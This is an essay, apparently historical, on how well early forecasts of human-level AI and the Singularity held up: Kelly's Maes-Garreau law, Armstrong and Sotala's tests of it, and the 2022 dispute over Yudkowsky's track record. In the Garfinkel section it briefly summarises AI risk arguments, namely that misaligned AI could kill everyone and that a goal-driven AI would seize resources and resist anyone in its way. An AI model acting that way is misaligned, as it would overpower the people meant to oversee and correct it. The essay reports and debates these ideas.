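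Goertzel accepted that AI might destroy humanity but had found no careful argument that it probably would. He also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AI safe. In the text, which IEET, a technology think tank, also published, he granted that a hard takeoff was possible but thought it very unlikely before a machine had obviously matched a highly intelligent person. He expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual, so people would have time to build artificial toddlers and household robots, study how they behaved, and decide what to do next. His team at Webmind had worked this way, learning mostly by building things that failed. But those programs were too weak to hurt anybody, so their failures could not show whether it is safe to learn the same way from a much stronger one.

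### Reading the two records

Bostrom's paper presents the argument and its updates in order on one page. The record is not quite complete, because he also revised the body when he added the first postscript in October 1998 and did not mark the changes. He labels his old work individually. On a page of "old, moldy items", he describes one introduction as obsolete, directs readers of his dissertation to the book that replaced it, and calls his master's thesis "boring". The 1997 paper isn't on the list. These labels are more informative than Yudkowsky's blanket notices because each concerns a single text.

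Goertzel's old forecasts are also still online, but in separate essays, talks and e-mails that seldom refer to one another. A reader of the 2007 talk would not learn that he had expected a self-rewriting program by about 2005. But Goertzel explains his failures far more fully than Bostrom explains his change of tone. In 2001 he described what his team had tried, what broke and which mistakes were his. Bostrom gave a probability in 2008 without saying how he reached it, and he added it only because readers might have misunderstood a word.

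Mishka, a less famous forecaster, kept his estimate, his defence of it and his admission that it had failed together on a web page headed *Futurist Thought and Singularity*, which neither Bostrom nor Goertzel did. In about 1998 he had estimated that people would have the technology needed for the Singularity between late 2010 and late 2014. In December 2010 he decided to keep this estimate and gave his reasons. In May 2020 he added underneath that the Singularity had obviously not happened and that progress in getting programs to write programs had been insufficient. The admission did not make him more cautious. By December 2022 he was hopeful again and thought the Singularity might be "really, really close".

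Bostrom's hardware forecast did well. Supercomputers passed 10¹⁷ operations a second in 2018, between his dates of 2015 and 2024. His guess about neuroscience, which he had called wild, was wrong. His forecast for superintelligence, "under 50 per cent by 2033", can't be scored properly because it covers both 49 per cent and 5 per cent. One common method squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is as bad as possible. If superintelligence arrives by 2033, a forecast of 49 per cent would score 0.26 and a forecast of 5 per cent would score 0.90.

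Goertzel's forecasts gave exact years but no probabilities, and some were conditional, so they can't all be counted as failures. The fairest test is the schedules he set for work already under way, where he knew the staff and the budget. He was too optimistic in 1999 and 2000, when he thought Webmind was nearly finished, and again in 2004, when his group planned to reach its next milestone within a year.

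## Kevin Kelly's charge that forecasters date the Singularity within their own lifetimes

Bostrom and Goertzel explained their dates by citing hardware, neuroscience and funding. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, suggested in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007) that forecasters put the Singularity within their own lifetimes because they hoped it would save them from dying.

### From a talk to a law

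Kelly got the idea from Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. Some of her colleagues hoped to live forever by copying their minds into computers. They thought the first superhuman AI would quickly work out how to do this, so they only had to stay alive until somebody built one. In 1993 Maes gave a talk in Linz called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". Brooks, her colleague at MIT, later wrote that she had listed everyone she could find who had publicly predicted mind copying. She compared their predicted dates with the years in which they would turn seventy, and according to Brooks the years "matched up for each of them".

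Maes did not publish the talk or keep her data, so Kelly started again. With a researcher's help, he gathered every prediction of the Singularity he could find and charted the dates against the forecasters' birthdays. In half of the cases, the predicted date fell within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming a lifespan of 100 years. The journalist Joel Garreau had noticed something similar about other technologies. Kelly therefore proposed the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the lifetime of the person making them.

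Kelly's evidence was much weaker than Maes's. Maes reportedly found that everybody's date fell when they would be about seventy. Kelly found that half of the dates fell before the forecaster turned 100, but half is not "most", and few people live that long.

The pattern Maes described, in which predicted dates bunch at the very end of people's lives, would also be much harder to explain without wishful thinking than the pattern in Kelly's law. A 25-year-old who expects AI within fifty years fits Kelly's law whatever her reasons, as does nearly any young optimist.

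Kelly's second explanation was that people find it hard to picture the world after their own deaths, so they place whatever they can imagine before then. This would lead even someone with no interest in immortality to the same dates. He also remarked that the average predicted date for the Singularity, 2040, was about when most baby boomers would be dead. But he listed other forecasts for 2040, including the peak of the world's population, which nobody hopes will save them from death.

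### The entry for 2005

Kelly's chart gave one year for each forecaster and no references. When a LessWrong reader doubted that Yudkowsky had ever predicted 2005, others found two possible sources, his recollection of the range of 2005 to 2020 and the 2005 target that depended on a hundred million dollars a year.

Kelly or his researcher had therefore listed either the earliest year of a range or a goal with an expensive condition. The middle of the range would have given 2012, and the forecaster's narrower guess of 2008 to 2015 would have given 2011. Another reader compared the entry to reporting that 100 people had attended an event after hearing that between 100 and 500 had.

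The entry misrepresented Yudkowsky's forecast. His range ran until 2020, but anyone reading the chart in 2007 would have thought he had already been proved wrong. The mistake did not change Kelly's count, however. The reader who found the range pointed out that the later date would not have contradicted Kelly's theory, since Yudkowsky would be only 41 by then.

One LessWrong reader thought the year was misleading for every forecaster he knew on the chart, including these four. Each age is how old the forecaster would be in the year listed.

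| Forecaster | Year listed | Age | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 2004 | 31 | He had spread his estimate over the whole century and beyond |
| Yudkowsky | 2005 | 26 | The year was the low end of a range |
| Kurzweil | 2045 | 97 | He expected mind copying and longer lives in the decade before |
| Minsky | 2070 | 143 | He had also said "5 to 500" years |

Kelly's researcher may have taken the year 2004 from Bostrom's hardware projection, where it is the earliest date. None of these four dates is near the forecaster's seventieth birthday. Two are about forty years too early to be a last-minute rescue from death, and Minsky would have had to live to 143 to see his. The reader was less sure about the forecasters he didn't know, but he had little confidence in the chart as a whole.

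Other compilers have taken different years from the same writings. AI Impacts, a project that studies when and how advanced AI might arrive, attributes a date of 2021 to "Staring into the Singularity" in its *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*. It dates the essay to 1996 but cites the 2001 version, which has the 2005 target.

### Armstrong and Sotala's test

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong, who organised the assessment of Kurzweil's predictions, and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute tested Kelly's claim on a larger collection. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had assembled it for the institute by searching the literature since 1950. Of its 257 predictions about AI, 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong and Sotala counted 62 of these as coming from experts and 33 from journalists, writers and other non-experts.

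Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, rounded down, but if a forecaster had given a year a 50 per cent chance, he used that year. He did not adjust the dates of people who had predicted only partial AI or only superintelligence. This method discards the forecasters' uncertainty, but it applies the same rules to everyone. Both men worked for organisations whose founders made such predictions, so it helps that they published the data for others to check.

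They could estimate the forecaster's expected lifespan for 55 of the predictions. For each one they subtracted the expected year of death from the predicted year of AI, so zero meant that AI was predicted for the year the forecaster was expected to die. Only 12 of the 55, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of zero. They concluded that the evidence did not support the Maes-Garreau law.

Their five-year margin was not ideal for testing a hope of survival, because it counted people who expected to die shortly before AI arrived. A rougher analysis of the same database, posted on LessWrong, separates predictions that fell within a person's lifetime from those that fell after it. Its author assumed that everyone lived to 80 and kept only each person's earliest prediction. Of 46 people, 19 expected AI in their lifetimes and 27 did not.

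The author gave the exact difference between predicted AI date and expected death for 37 people. Nine of them put AI in the year of their expected death or the ten years before it, compared with three in the eleven years before that and six in the eleven years after. This bump is where Maes's theory predicts, but it is small enough that moving three or four people would remove it. If wishful thinking affected the dates, it affected a minority of them.

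### Twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the old joke that AI is always about twenty years off, and found more support for it than for Kelly's law. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34 per cent) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39 per cent). They called the expert result "weak evidence" that experts prefer such dates. A popular explanation is that a forecaster who chooses them can claim to be working on something important without much risk of being proved wrong before retirement.

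Yudkowsky's forecasts of 2021, made in 1996, and 2020, made in 1999, both fit the pattern. But his forecast of 2008, like most of Goertzel's ten-year forecasts, would come due while the forecaster was still in mid-career, and Kurzweil's 2029 was thirty years away when he first named it. Fear of being proved wrong doesn't explain a date only a few years away.

Armstrong and Sotala were most worried by how similar the experts' predictions were to the non-experts'. Predictions within each group were often fifty years apart, and the two spreads were nearly the same. They argued that this was to be expected, since experts develop good judgement mainly when they soon learn whether they were right, and nobody forecasting the first human-level AI gets that feedback. They also distinguished "grind", steady work whose duration people can estimate, from insight, which is much harder to schedule. In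 their view, anyone who derives a date from computing power has to show that AI needs only grind, and forecasters often don't.

In a LessWrong discussion headed *How We're Predicting AI*, one reader suggested that expert and non-expert forecasts might be similar because experts were converging on a date around the middle of the century and non-experts were sensibly copying them. Armstrong had seen little sign of this, because forecasters rarely cited one another. The reader answered that people absorb estimates from their background reading without citing them. If he was right, the non-experts got their dates from experts, so the similarity doesn't show that expertise is useless, and the 95 predictions represent fewer than 95 independent opinions.

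The lack of feedback is the stronger argument, because it doesn't depend on how the dates are distributed. Instead of counting dates, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines the reasoning behind five well-known predictions, including the one from the Dartmouth conference that launched the field.

### The re-analysis by AI Impacts

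AI Impacts later edited the database and tested Kelly's claim differently. If everybody lived to 80 and expected AI in the year of their death, a 30-year-old would predict it in 50 years and a 70-year-old in 10, so age and predicted waiting time would have a correlation of −1. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017, which is almost none.

AI Impacts acknowledged that some other effect might be hiding the law. A LessWrong commenter had already suggested that older researchers who remembered the AI boom and bust of the 1980s had pushed their dates back, and that young people who chose to work on general AI tended to be those who thought it was close. Both effects would make older people expect AI later than younger people, offsetting some of the pattern Kelly expected. But they would have to offset it almost exactly to leave a correlation so close to zero.

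More importantly, both tests concern human-level AI, whereas Maes studied predictions about copying minds. A computer that can hold a copy of someone's mind might save that person's life, which a machine that does office work as well as a person won't do. AI Impacts therefore thought the law might still hold for mind copying and the Singularity. Since Maes's data are gone, nobody can check her original result.

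Yudkowsky's later views fit Kelly's theory poorly. By 2021 he had implied that his median date for AGI was well before 2050, within his expected lifetime, but he also expected AGI built with anything like present methods to kill everyone, including him. AI Impacts proposed a more general test of this kind, checking whether people who think AI will be good for society also expect it sooner.

In AI Impacts' edited database, the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median forecasts treated AI as less likely than not until 2033 and more likely than not from 2037. People working on general AI were more optimistic than other AI researchers. Predictions made before and after 2000 allowed about the same number of years for AI to arrive, although six from before 1980 were probably too early even by the standards of the rest. By this measure, Yudkowsky's and Goertzel's forecasts for 2008 to 2020 were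 unusually early for their time.

### Which forecasts people remember

A collection of public predictions leaves out everyone who never made one. People who think AI is a century away have little reason to say so publicly, and some researchers who had lived through the 1980s avoided giving dates for fear of raising expectations again. Kelly's search probably left out still more people. One commenter thought it had missed those who didn't use the word "Singularity", such as Stephen Hawking and Martin Rees, who expected superintelligent machines eventually but long after their own deaths.

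AI Impacts (2015) found that surveys of researchers gave median dates roughly a decade later than statements that similar people had volunteered. This suggests that the bias makes forecast dates about that much earlier, though part of the difference could come from how the surveys worded their questions.

Bold dates also spread further than cautious ones, and people change them as they repeat them. On LessWrong, one critic remembered a number of people predicting the Singularity for 2000, beginning with Alan Turing. Another reader pointed out that Turing had written only that machines could pass his test in about fifty years, a claim about conversation. The critic conceded the point, and a quick search turned up no citations for the others. He gave this as one reason for not writing a post about failed Singularity predictions.

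People who compile forecasts choose which ones to quote. Between 1996 and 2002, Yudkowsky gave about a dozen dates, and Kelly's chart uses the earliest. A single year is also easier to chart than a range with conditions.

Lists of failed forecasts are also biased toward predictions of early dates, even when the compiler is scrupulous. Suppose that in 1990 fifty people predicted AI in 15 years and fifty predicted it in 60, and that AI actually arrives in 2030. The first group was 25 years too early and the second was 20 years too late. But a list of failures compiled in 2010 would contain all fifty optimists and none of the others, because their date had not yet come. The same problem weakens Armstrong and Sotala's finding that 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest, since by 2012 only old or short-range forecasts could have failed.

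Selective quotation does not excuse a wrong forecast, such as Yudkowsky's message of January 2001, which gave 2008 as the expected date. It matters when a reader uses a few quoted failures to judge how often a person or a whole movement gets things wrong, because that judgement also requires the forecasts that nobody repeated. The commenter who criticised Kelly's chart suggested choosing people for some reason other than their predictions, such as their knowledge of AI, and asking each for a range of years with a probability attached.

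## The 2022 dispute over Yudkowsky's track record

In June 2022 Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, posted *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, in which he deliberately collected some of Yudkowsky's worst predictions. He posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Many people in that movement worried about AI, partly because of Yudkowsky.

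Yudkowsky's post "Death with Dignity", published on LessWrong on 1 April, prompted the dispute. He wrote that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, would almost certainly kill everyone. Some readers thought the date meant he was joking, and others thought he was telling them to give up. He was serious, but he wanted people to keep working to raise the odds of survival while accepting that they would probably fail.

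The essay alarmed many people, although Garfinkel found no substantial new arguments in it, so he inferred that they were trusting Yudkowsky's judgement more than weighing his reasons. Rob, a commenter who worked at MIRI, disagreed because Yudkowsky had explained his views at great length in the debates published in late 2021. Another commenter doubted that many people had read those debates, which were long, badly organised and had no summaries.

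Garfinkel thought excessive alarm would lead people to neglect other threats, make them anxious, and put off useful recruits. He estimated a low-to-mid single-digit percent chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century, which he still considered extremely high. He concluded that people should not defer to Yudkowsky's estimate more than to that of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He granted that Yudkowsky had probably thought about it longer than anybody and had helped invent the arguments. These would normally be reasons to trust him more, but Garfinkel believed Yudkowsky's forecasting record cancelled them out.

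### The six examples

| Forecast or belief | Period | Garfinkel's label |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology by 2010, with extinction as the default result | Up to 1999 | Fairly clear-cut |
| His own team builds superhuman AI, probably around 2008 or 2010 | 2001 | Fairly clear-cut |
| A small team sets off a sudden takeoff with little computing power | 2008 | Somewhat disputable |
| The early arguments for AI risk are close to decisive | Early 2010s | Somewhat disputable |
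| "Coherence arguments" strongly support the case for AI risk | Mid-2010s | Somewhat disputable |
| He has not acknowledged this mixed record | To 2022 | Somewhat meta |

Garfinkel called the list cherry-picked and expected a fuller survey to give a better impression of Yudkowsky. He also thought there was about a 50% chance he would have to correct something in the post.

His first example is right about the date. Yudkowsky did write that his own guess for nanotechnology was "no later than 2010", and it did not arrive by then. But "extinction by default" is stronger than the text Garfinkel quoted, in which Yudkowsky allowed for repeated cycles of "nanowar-and-regrowth", which would require survivors. In the Plan, Yudkowsky had also called it "equally possible" that AI and nanotechnology would advance at a more relaxed rate. Rob pointed out that the date was close to Drexler's, though he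 admitted that following a mistaken expert is not generally an excuse.

Garfinkel's second example depends on a passage in which Yudkowsky guessed that his AI would pass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020. Oli, one of Garfinkel's sharpest critics in the comments, objected that the same passage contains the words "only a guess". Rob agreed that the passage was more hedged than Garfinkel's summary, but thought it overconfident even for its time. Yudkowsky's message of January 2001, in which he ruled out 2025 as too late, supports Garfinkel's argument better than this passage does.

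Garfinkel supported this example with three pieces of the institute's technical work. According to its documentation, Flare would include concepts "that have never been seen before", and by 2005 Yudkowsky seemed to think a successor to his "Levels of Organization" theory might let a very small team build AGI. Garfinkel admitted he had not read one of the design papers or properly read another. He judged them by their results, since as far as he knew nobody had built anything important on them.

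Gwern, a writer who had followed Yudkowsky's work on SL4 since about 2003, had found the premise of Flare "ludicrous" at the time but said that almost no effort went into it. He defended the theory papers and argued that Yudkowsky had never denied that methods like today's neural networks could work, only that people could make them safe. Garfinkel replied that a theory whose successor was supposed to produce AGI should have led somewhere by now, even slowly. That seems the fairer test of what Yudkowsky had claimed for the theory.

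#### Takeoff and the arguments for risk

Garfinkel took his third example from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson, in which Yudkowsky described a team that goes down into a basement with a few deep insights and comes back with an AI that can reprogram itself. Garfinkel found Yudkowsky's reasons too weak for such an extreme claim. One reason was that the human genome takes up less than a gigabyte. Garfinkel answered that a mind might need only a short program and still be held back mainly by a lack of computing power.

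Garfinkel's main text is misleading in one place. He wrote that Yudkowsky had suggested economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude, a factor of 100 billion billion, in little more than a week. The figure was Hanson's, and Yudkowsky answered that it "doesn't sound right" except for the last stretch, once the AI has nanotechnology. He expected that it would first take some years to bring the AI to a critical point. Garfinkel quoted this answer in a footnote and argued, correctly, that even ten orders of magnitude would be extreme, but readers who skipped the footnote would misunderstand Yudkowsky's forecast.

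Commenters disagreed about who had won the 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson. Oli thought Yudkowsky was approximately right and cited Christiano as saying that Hanson's predictions looked particularly bad. Christiano corrected him, saying that Hanson's dates for AI looked bad, but that events had looked more like Hanson's view on whether progress would be continuous and spread across many projects. Oli changed his comment. Gwern was amazed that anyone could credit Hanson, who had expected many specialised systems, when a few dozen lines of general-purpose code were now taking over one field after another. Garfinkel conceded that Hanson had admired Cyc, a project to type common sense into a computer by hand, which had turned out to be a dead end. He still thought Hanson was closer on the importance of computing power and data.

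These people were judging different parts of the same forecast. Yudkowsky was more accurate than Hanson about how general the programs would be and less accurate about how much computing power they would need. Rob, who sided with Yudkowsky overall, agreed that Yudkowsky had underestimated the computing power and put too much weight on machines improving themselves.

Garfinkel's fourth example was Yudkowsky's degree of confidence in doom. Yudkowsky later recalled putting the chance at around 50 per cent in the early 2010s, and Garfinkel thought the arguments of the time had too many gaps to justify that. He had been making this criticism for some time. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) is an interview with him about Bostrom's book, the "brain in a box" and what follows if progress is smooth.

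Garfinkel saw sudden takeoff as the central premise of the old arguments. Oli replied that they didn't need it, because an AI that took four years to leave humans behind would be about as dangerous as one that took a week. Garfinkel pointed to Yudkowsky's 2016 summary for Caplan, which listed rapid gains in capability as one of three premises. Oli agreed that the arguments assumed a takeoff of somewhere between a week and ten years. This narrowed the dispute considerably, because that range includes what Christiano calls a slow takeoff.

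The fifth example starts from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways behaves as if it were maximising a numerical score. Some people inferred that a smart AI will be consistent, and will therefore pursue a goal single-mindedly, seize resources and resist anyone in its way. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had objected to this reasoning, but he explained in the comments that he did not reject every argument of the kind. He thought, for example, that people will build AIs to achieve things, and that such AIs may well have separate goals that could be bad. Garfinkel later wrote that he would add caveats to this example or drop it.

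#### Whether he had owned up

Garfinkel's last complaint was that Yudkowsky had not publicly taken his failed forecasts into account. Garfinkel knew about the 2008 posts and the notices disowning the early work, but read them as explaining why Yudkowsky had been slow to see AI as dangerous. Rob replied by listing titles of the posts, such as "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth", and asked which error Garfinkel wanted Yudkowsky to write about that he had not covered. The dates Yudkowsky forecast were such an error, since the 2008 posts hardly discuss them.

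Oli found better evidence in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, where Yudkowsky quoted his own teenage forecasts. Oli read this as a plain admission that Yudkowsky had been wrong and would not make the same mistakes again, though he granted that the reference was obscure and took a lot of context to understand. So Garfinkel went too far in suggesting that Yudkowsky had never acknowledged these errors. But in the dialogue Yudkowsky also excused his younger self and left out the forecast of 2008. He did not explain what the nanotechnology scare had taught him about predicting doom, which Garfinkel had specifically asked for.

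Garfinkel said Yudkowsky had not had time to check the post before it went up. Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have joined the discussion below it.

### Essays written at school

Oli compared the nanotechnology example to digging up old high-school essays. At school, he himself had believed that American surveillance would make the economy collapse and that any given nuclear power station was quite likely to explode within the year. He thought he could find worse opinions from every leader in effective altruism, and that Yudkowsky was open to this attack only because he had written his opinions down.

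The comparison was a little unfair to Garfinkel, who had twice mentioned Yudkowsky's age in the post. Another commenter objected that "barely 20" is not high school. Oli explained that he grew up in Germany and was still in school at 19, and that Yudkowsky first wrote the nanotechnology essay at about 17.

Garfinkel's better answer was that few schoolchildren act on their essays, whereas Yudkowsky had concluded that a new technology would probably kill everyone within about a decade, co-founded an institute, and spent years working on the problem. Rob accepted these facts, but said that if two young people hold equally strange beliefs and only one acts on them, he thinks worse of the one who does nothing. Oli said that as a teenager he had put much of his time into fighting surveillance.

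Rob's point seems right as a judgement of character, but Garfinkel was asking about accuracy. Acting on a forecast shows that the forecaster meant it, so its failure is more informative than that of a passing remark.

Oli also argued that Yudkowsky had disowned the texts. Commenters replied that disowning an opinion doesn't erase the forecast from a person's record, and that if Yudkowsky could discount his forecasts after seeing them fail, so could everybody else. The second reply gets the order of events slightly wrong. Yudkowsky called his writing from 2001 and earlier obsolete before September 2008, when the range of 2005 to 2020 still had more than eleven years to run, so his notice deserves more credit than a retraction after the fact. But he did not mention the range in the notice, so it doesn't show that he had stopped believing in those years.

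### The price of original work

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought Garfinkel had misunderstood what makes a thinker worth following. He wrote that a "mixed track record is the price of entry" for breaking new ground, and that most people without one have never made a big claim. He agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident, but recommended correcting for this and then giving the corrected view a lot of weight, because he thought ideas as good as Yudkowsky's were rare.

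He tried to show with some arithmetic how little the exact probabilities matter. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90 per cent sure of the ideas behind his research, and every other researcher gives them 10 per cent. Halve his figure to allow for overconfidence and give it 30 per cent of the weight:

0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%

Listening to Yudkowsky only doubles the estimate, from 10 to about 20 per cent, and Ngo thought a factor of two would rarely change a funding decision.

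Shah replied with a different decision, the choice that someone who wants to prevent human extinction faces between working on AI and working on another risk, such as engineered pandemics. If AI is 99.99 per cent likely to kill everyone, preventing a pandemic helps in only one future in 10,000. At 95 per cent it helps in one in 20, and at 50 per cent in half of them. Nobody in the exchange was sure of Yudkowsky's actual estimate. Shah had heard 99.99 per cent second-hand, while another commenter guessed about 95 and thought the higher figure excluded "miracles".

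Ngo replied that nobody should adopt another person's estimates one question at a time, and that people should instead divide their resources among whole worldviews. Shah thought this reasonable but pointed out that people would still have to decide how much to give each worldview, which was the subject of Garfinkel's post.

Gwern made the strongest case for giving Yudkowsky credit. He wrote that in the 1990s even people on SL4 assumed that any AI would automatically be friendly, and that the organisations whose researchers now disagreed with Yudkowsky's exact scenario would not exist without him. Garfinkel compared Yudkowsky to somebody who in 2020 put the chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years at 50 per cent. After Russia invaded Ukraine, other people raised their estimates, though to nowhere near 50 per cent. They had moved towards the forecaster's view, but the forecaster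 had probably still been overconfident.

Another commenter questioned who had been first to one of the central ideas in the argument for AI risk. On 6 December 1998, Yudkowsky argued on the Extropians list that a superintelligent AI ought to choose its own morality. Bostrom answered that an AI could be highly intelligent and have no motive to act morally. Yudkowsky was initially wrong on this point and didn't fully accept it for about another four years, though he played an enormous part in spreading the idea.

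Recognising a danger early is also weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems. A commenter observed that someone generally biased towards expecting doom will spend more time looking for dangers, and so is more likely to find a real one that others have missed. Such a person could deserve great credit for finding the danger and still greatly overestimate its probability.

### What one failed forecast is worth

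One commenter doubted that the nanotechnology forecast should count against Yudkowsky, because if he had been right, nobody would be alive to notice. Another replied with a hypothetical in which terrorists have tied you up beside your friend Eli, who is 99 per cent sure that a device across the room is a bomb with an even chance of exploding every minute. After twelve hours without an explosion, Eli says he is pretty sure there is a bomb in the light fixture too. The first commenter conceded that surviving was evidence against Eli.

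How much evidence is it, though, when more than twenty years separate the two warnings? Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two kinds of people who make confident, dramatic forecasts. Reliable ones are right 60 per cent of the time and alarmists 10 per cent. Knowing nothing else about a 20-year-old forecaster, you think either kind equally likely. His forecast then fails, which happens to 40 per cent of reliable people's forecasts and 90 per cent of alarmists'. The chance that he was reliable at 20 is now

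0.5 × 0.4 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 31%.

He makes another dramatic forecast at 42, Yudkowsky's age in the spring of 2022. Judging it requires knowing how much he still resembles his 20-year-old self. Suppose there is some probability that he has kept the same disposition, and that otherwise we know no more about him than about a stranger, who is equally likely to be either kind.

| What you know or assume | Chance he is reliable at 42 | Chance the new forecast is right |
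|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the early forecast | 50% | 35% |
| It failed; 80% chance he has not changed | 35% | 27% |
| It failed; 20% chance he has not changed | 46% | 33% |

The first assumption about change is close to that of Garfinkel, who did not think 20 was all that young and expected people's style of thought at that age to predict their later style. The second is closer to Oli's. The old failure lowers trust in the new forecast by about eight percentage points under the first assumption and two under the second, which is far from refuting it. Under Oli's assumption, finding more failures from the same age would lower trust only a little further. Even certainty that the young man was an alarmist would reduce the chance that the new forecast is right only to 30 per cent.

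The example leaves out how the critic found the failure. Suppose the young man made five independent forecasts of this kind and the critic searched them for a failure. The critic would find at least one 92 per cent of the time if the man was a reliable forecaster, and virtually always if he was an alarmist. Finding one therefore lowers the chance that he was reliable only from 50 to 48 per cent, which is why the charge of cherry-picking matters. One commenter made the point with the example of a woman known for her goodness. If a detective hired to find everything bad she has ever done comes back with a short list, people might reasonably think better of her than before.

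Garfinkel's sample was less biased than that, because Yudkowsky had not made many unrelated forecasts and dropped the ones that failed. Fear of nanotechnology and hope of building AI first motivated his work at the time. The two forecasts were also closely connected, so their failures are not two independent pieces of evidence.

Yudkowsky's behaviour in between also helps to show which assumption about change is better. Rob recalled that before deep learning took off, Yudkowsky probably expected AI later than other people who worried about it, and expected computers to take longer to master Go than his colleague Shulman did. He also lost money betting against AlphaGo, a mistake that someone who always thinks technology is about to arrive would not have made. He seems to have changed when he expects technology to arrive far more than how confidently he makes predictions.

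### What Garfinkel took back

Garfinkel later posted a long list of second thoughts about *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He now thought he had given too little support for his central claim. He had listed reasons for and against trusting Yudkowsky and asserted that they balanced, but had done little to weigh them. He wrote that he should have either defended the claim properly or presented the post simply as some evidence about how reliable Yudkowsky's estimates are.

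He also explained where the examples came from. Some years before, he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the history of the AI risk community, and had come away thinking that a dramatic and overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky at every stage of his career. He meant to write that, but realised he could not show that the beliefs in his examples were the main ones of each period, since he had taken the first examples that came to mind. He did not want to spend the time on a full survey, so he dropped the claim and labelled the examples cherry-picked.

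Oli noticed that Garfinkel's second thoughts still included a version of the claim, referring to "each stage" of Yudkowsky's career. The two clear failures both came from the beginning of that career. The later examples are arguments that Garfinkel found weak but Oli, Rob and others still thought strong. Without those examples, the pattern is limited to one period, when Yudkowsky was around 20.

Garfinkel stood by the comparison between the old forecast and the new. In both, Yudkowsky expected an emerging technology to kill everyone soon and was far more confident of it than most people who had studied the question. Garfinkel found this "strikingly analogous" and therefore much more relevant than an ordinary youthful mistake. The resemblance is real, and it is the best reason to think the old failure still matters. But a critic looking for the origins of a present belief will naturally notice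 old beliefs that resemble it. The forecast about Go, which does not resemble it, is not on the list.

Ngo thought much of the quarrel could have been avoided if Garfinkel had said from the start that people were overreacting to "Death with Dignity" and then explained where he thought Yudkowsky was overconfident. Several others were grateful for the post as it was. One newcomer had assumed Yudkowsky's past contained no such glaring errors, and had wondered why so few people questioned his confidence.

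### Later uses of the old forecasts

Forecasts that Garfinkel quoted have since appeared elsewhere, including in the anonymous archive of failed forecasts. The online tracker that lists Bostrom's paper under 2033 has a fuller version of the 2001 passage, including the words "I would guess" and the range of 2005 to 2020. Its compiler lists the forecast under a single predicted year, 2010, but adds in a note below that nothing had happened by 2020 either. The compiler quotes the forecast fairly but labels it unfairly, much as with Kelly's chart. The compiler also writes that Yudkowsky publicly cited this class of prediction as an error, which is roughly true of the 2021 dialogue, although he also made excuses there.

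Yudkowsky's defenders have been selective too. One of Garfinkel's critics called the 1999 estimate of 2020, which another commenter had just quoted as a blunder, a good prediction. He did so because he expected superhuman AI during the 2020s and thought almost everyone else in 1999 would have dismissed the idea or put it much further off. If such a machine appears by 2030, the estimate will have been closer than most. But Yudkowsky gave 2008 both before and after that estimate, so citing only 2020 as evidence of his foresight is as selective as citing only 2005 as evidence of his poor judgment.

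Readers' opinions of Yudkowsky's record seem to differ a good deal between forums. In August 2023 a blogger posted an essay on two forums where readers vote on posts, calling him "frequently, confidently, egregiously wrong" and linking to Garfinkel's post. The essay stood at 47 points on the Effective Altruism Forum and at minus 32 on LessWrong, the site that grew out of Yudkowsky's own blog posts.
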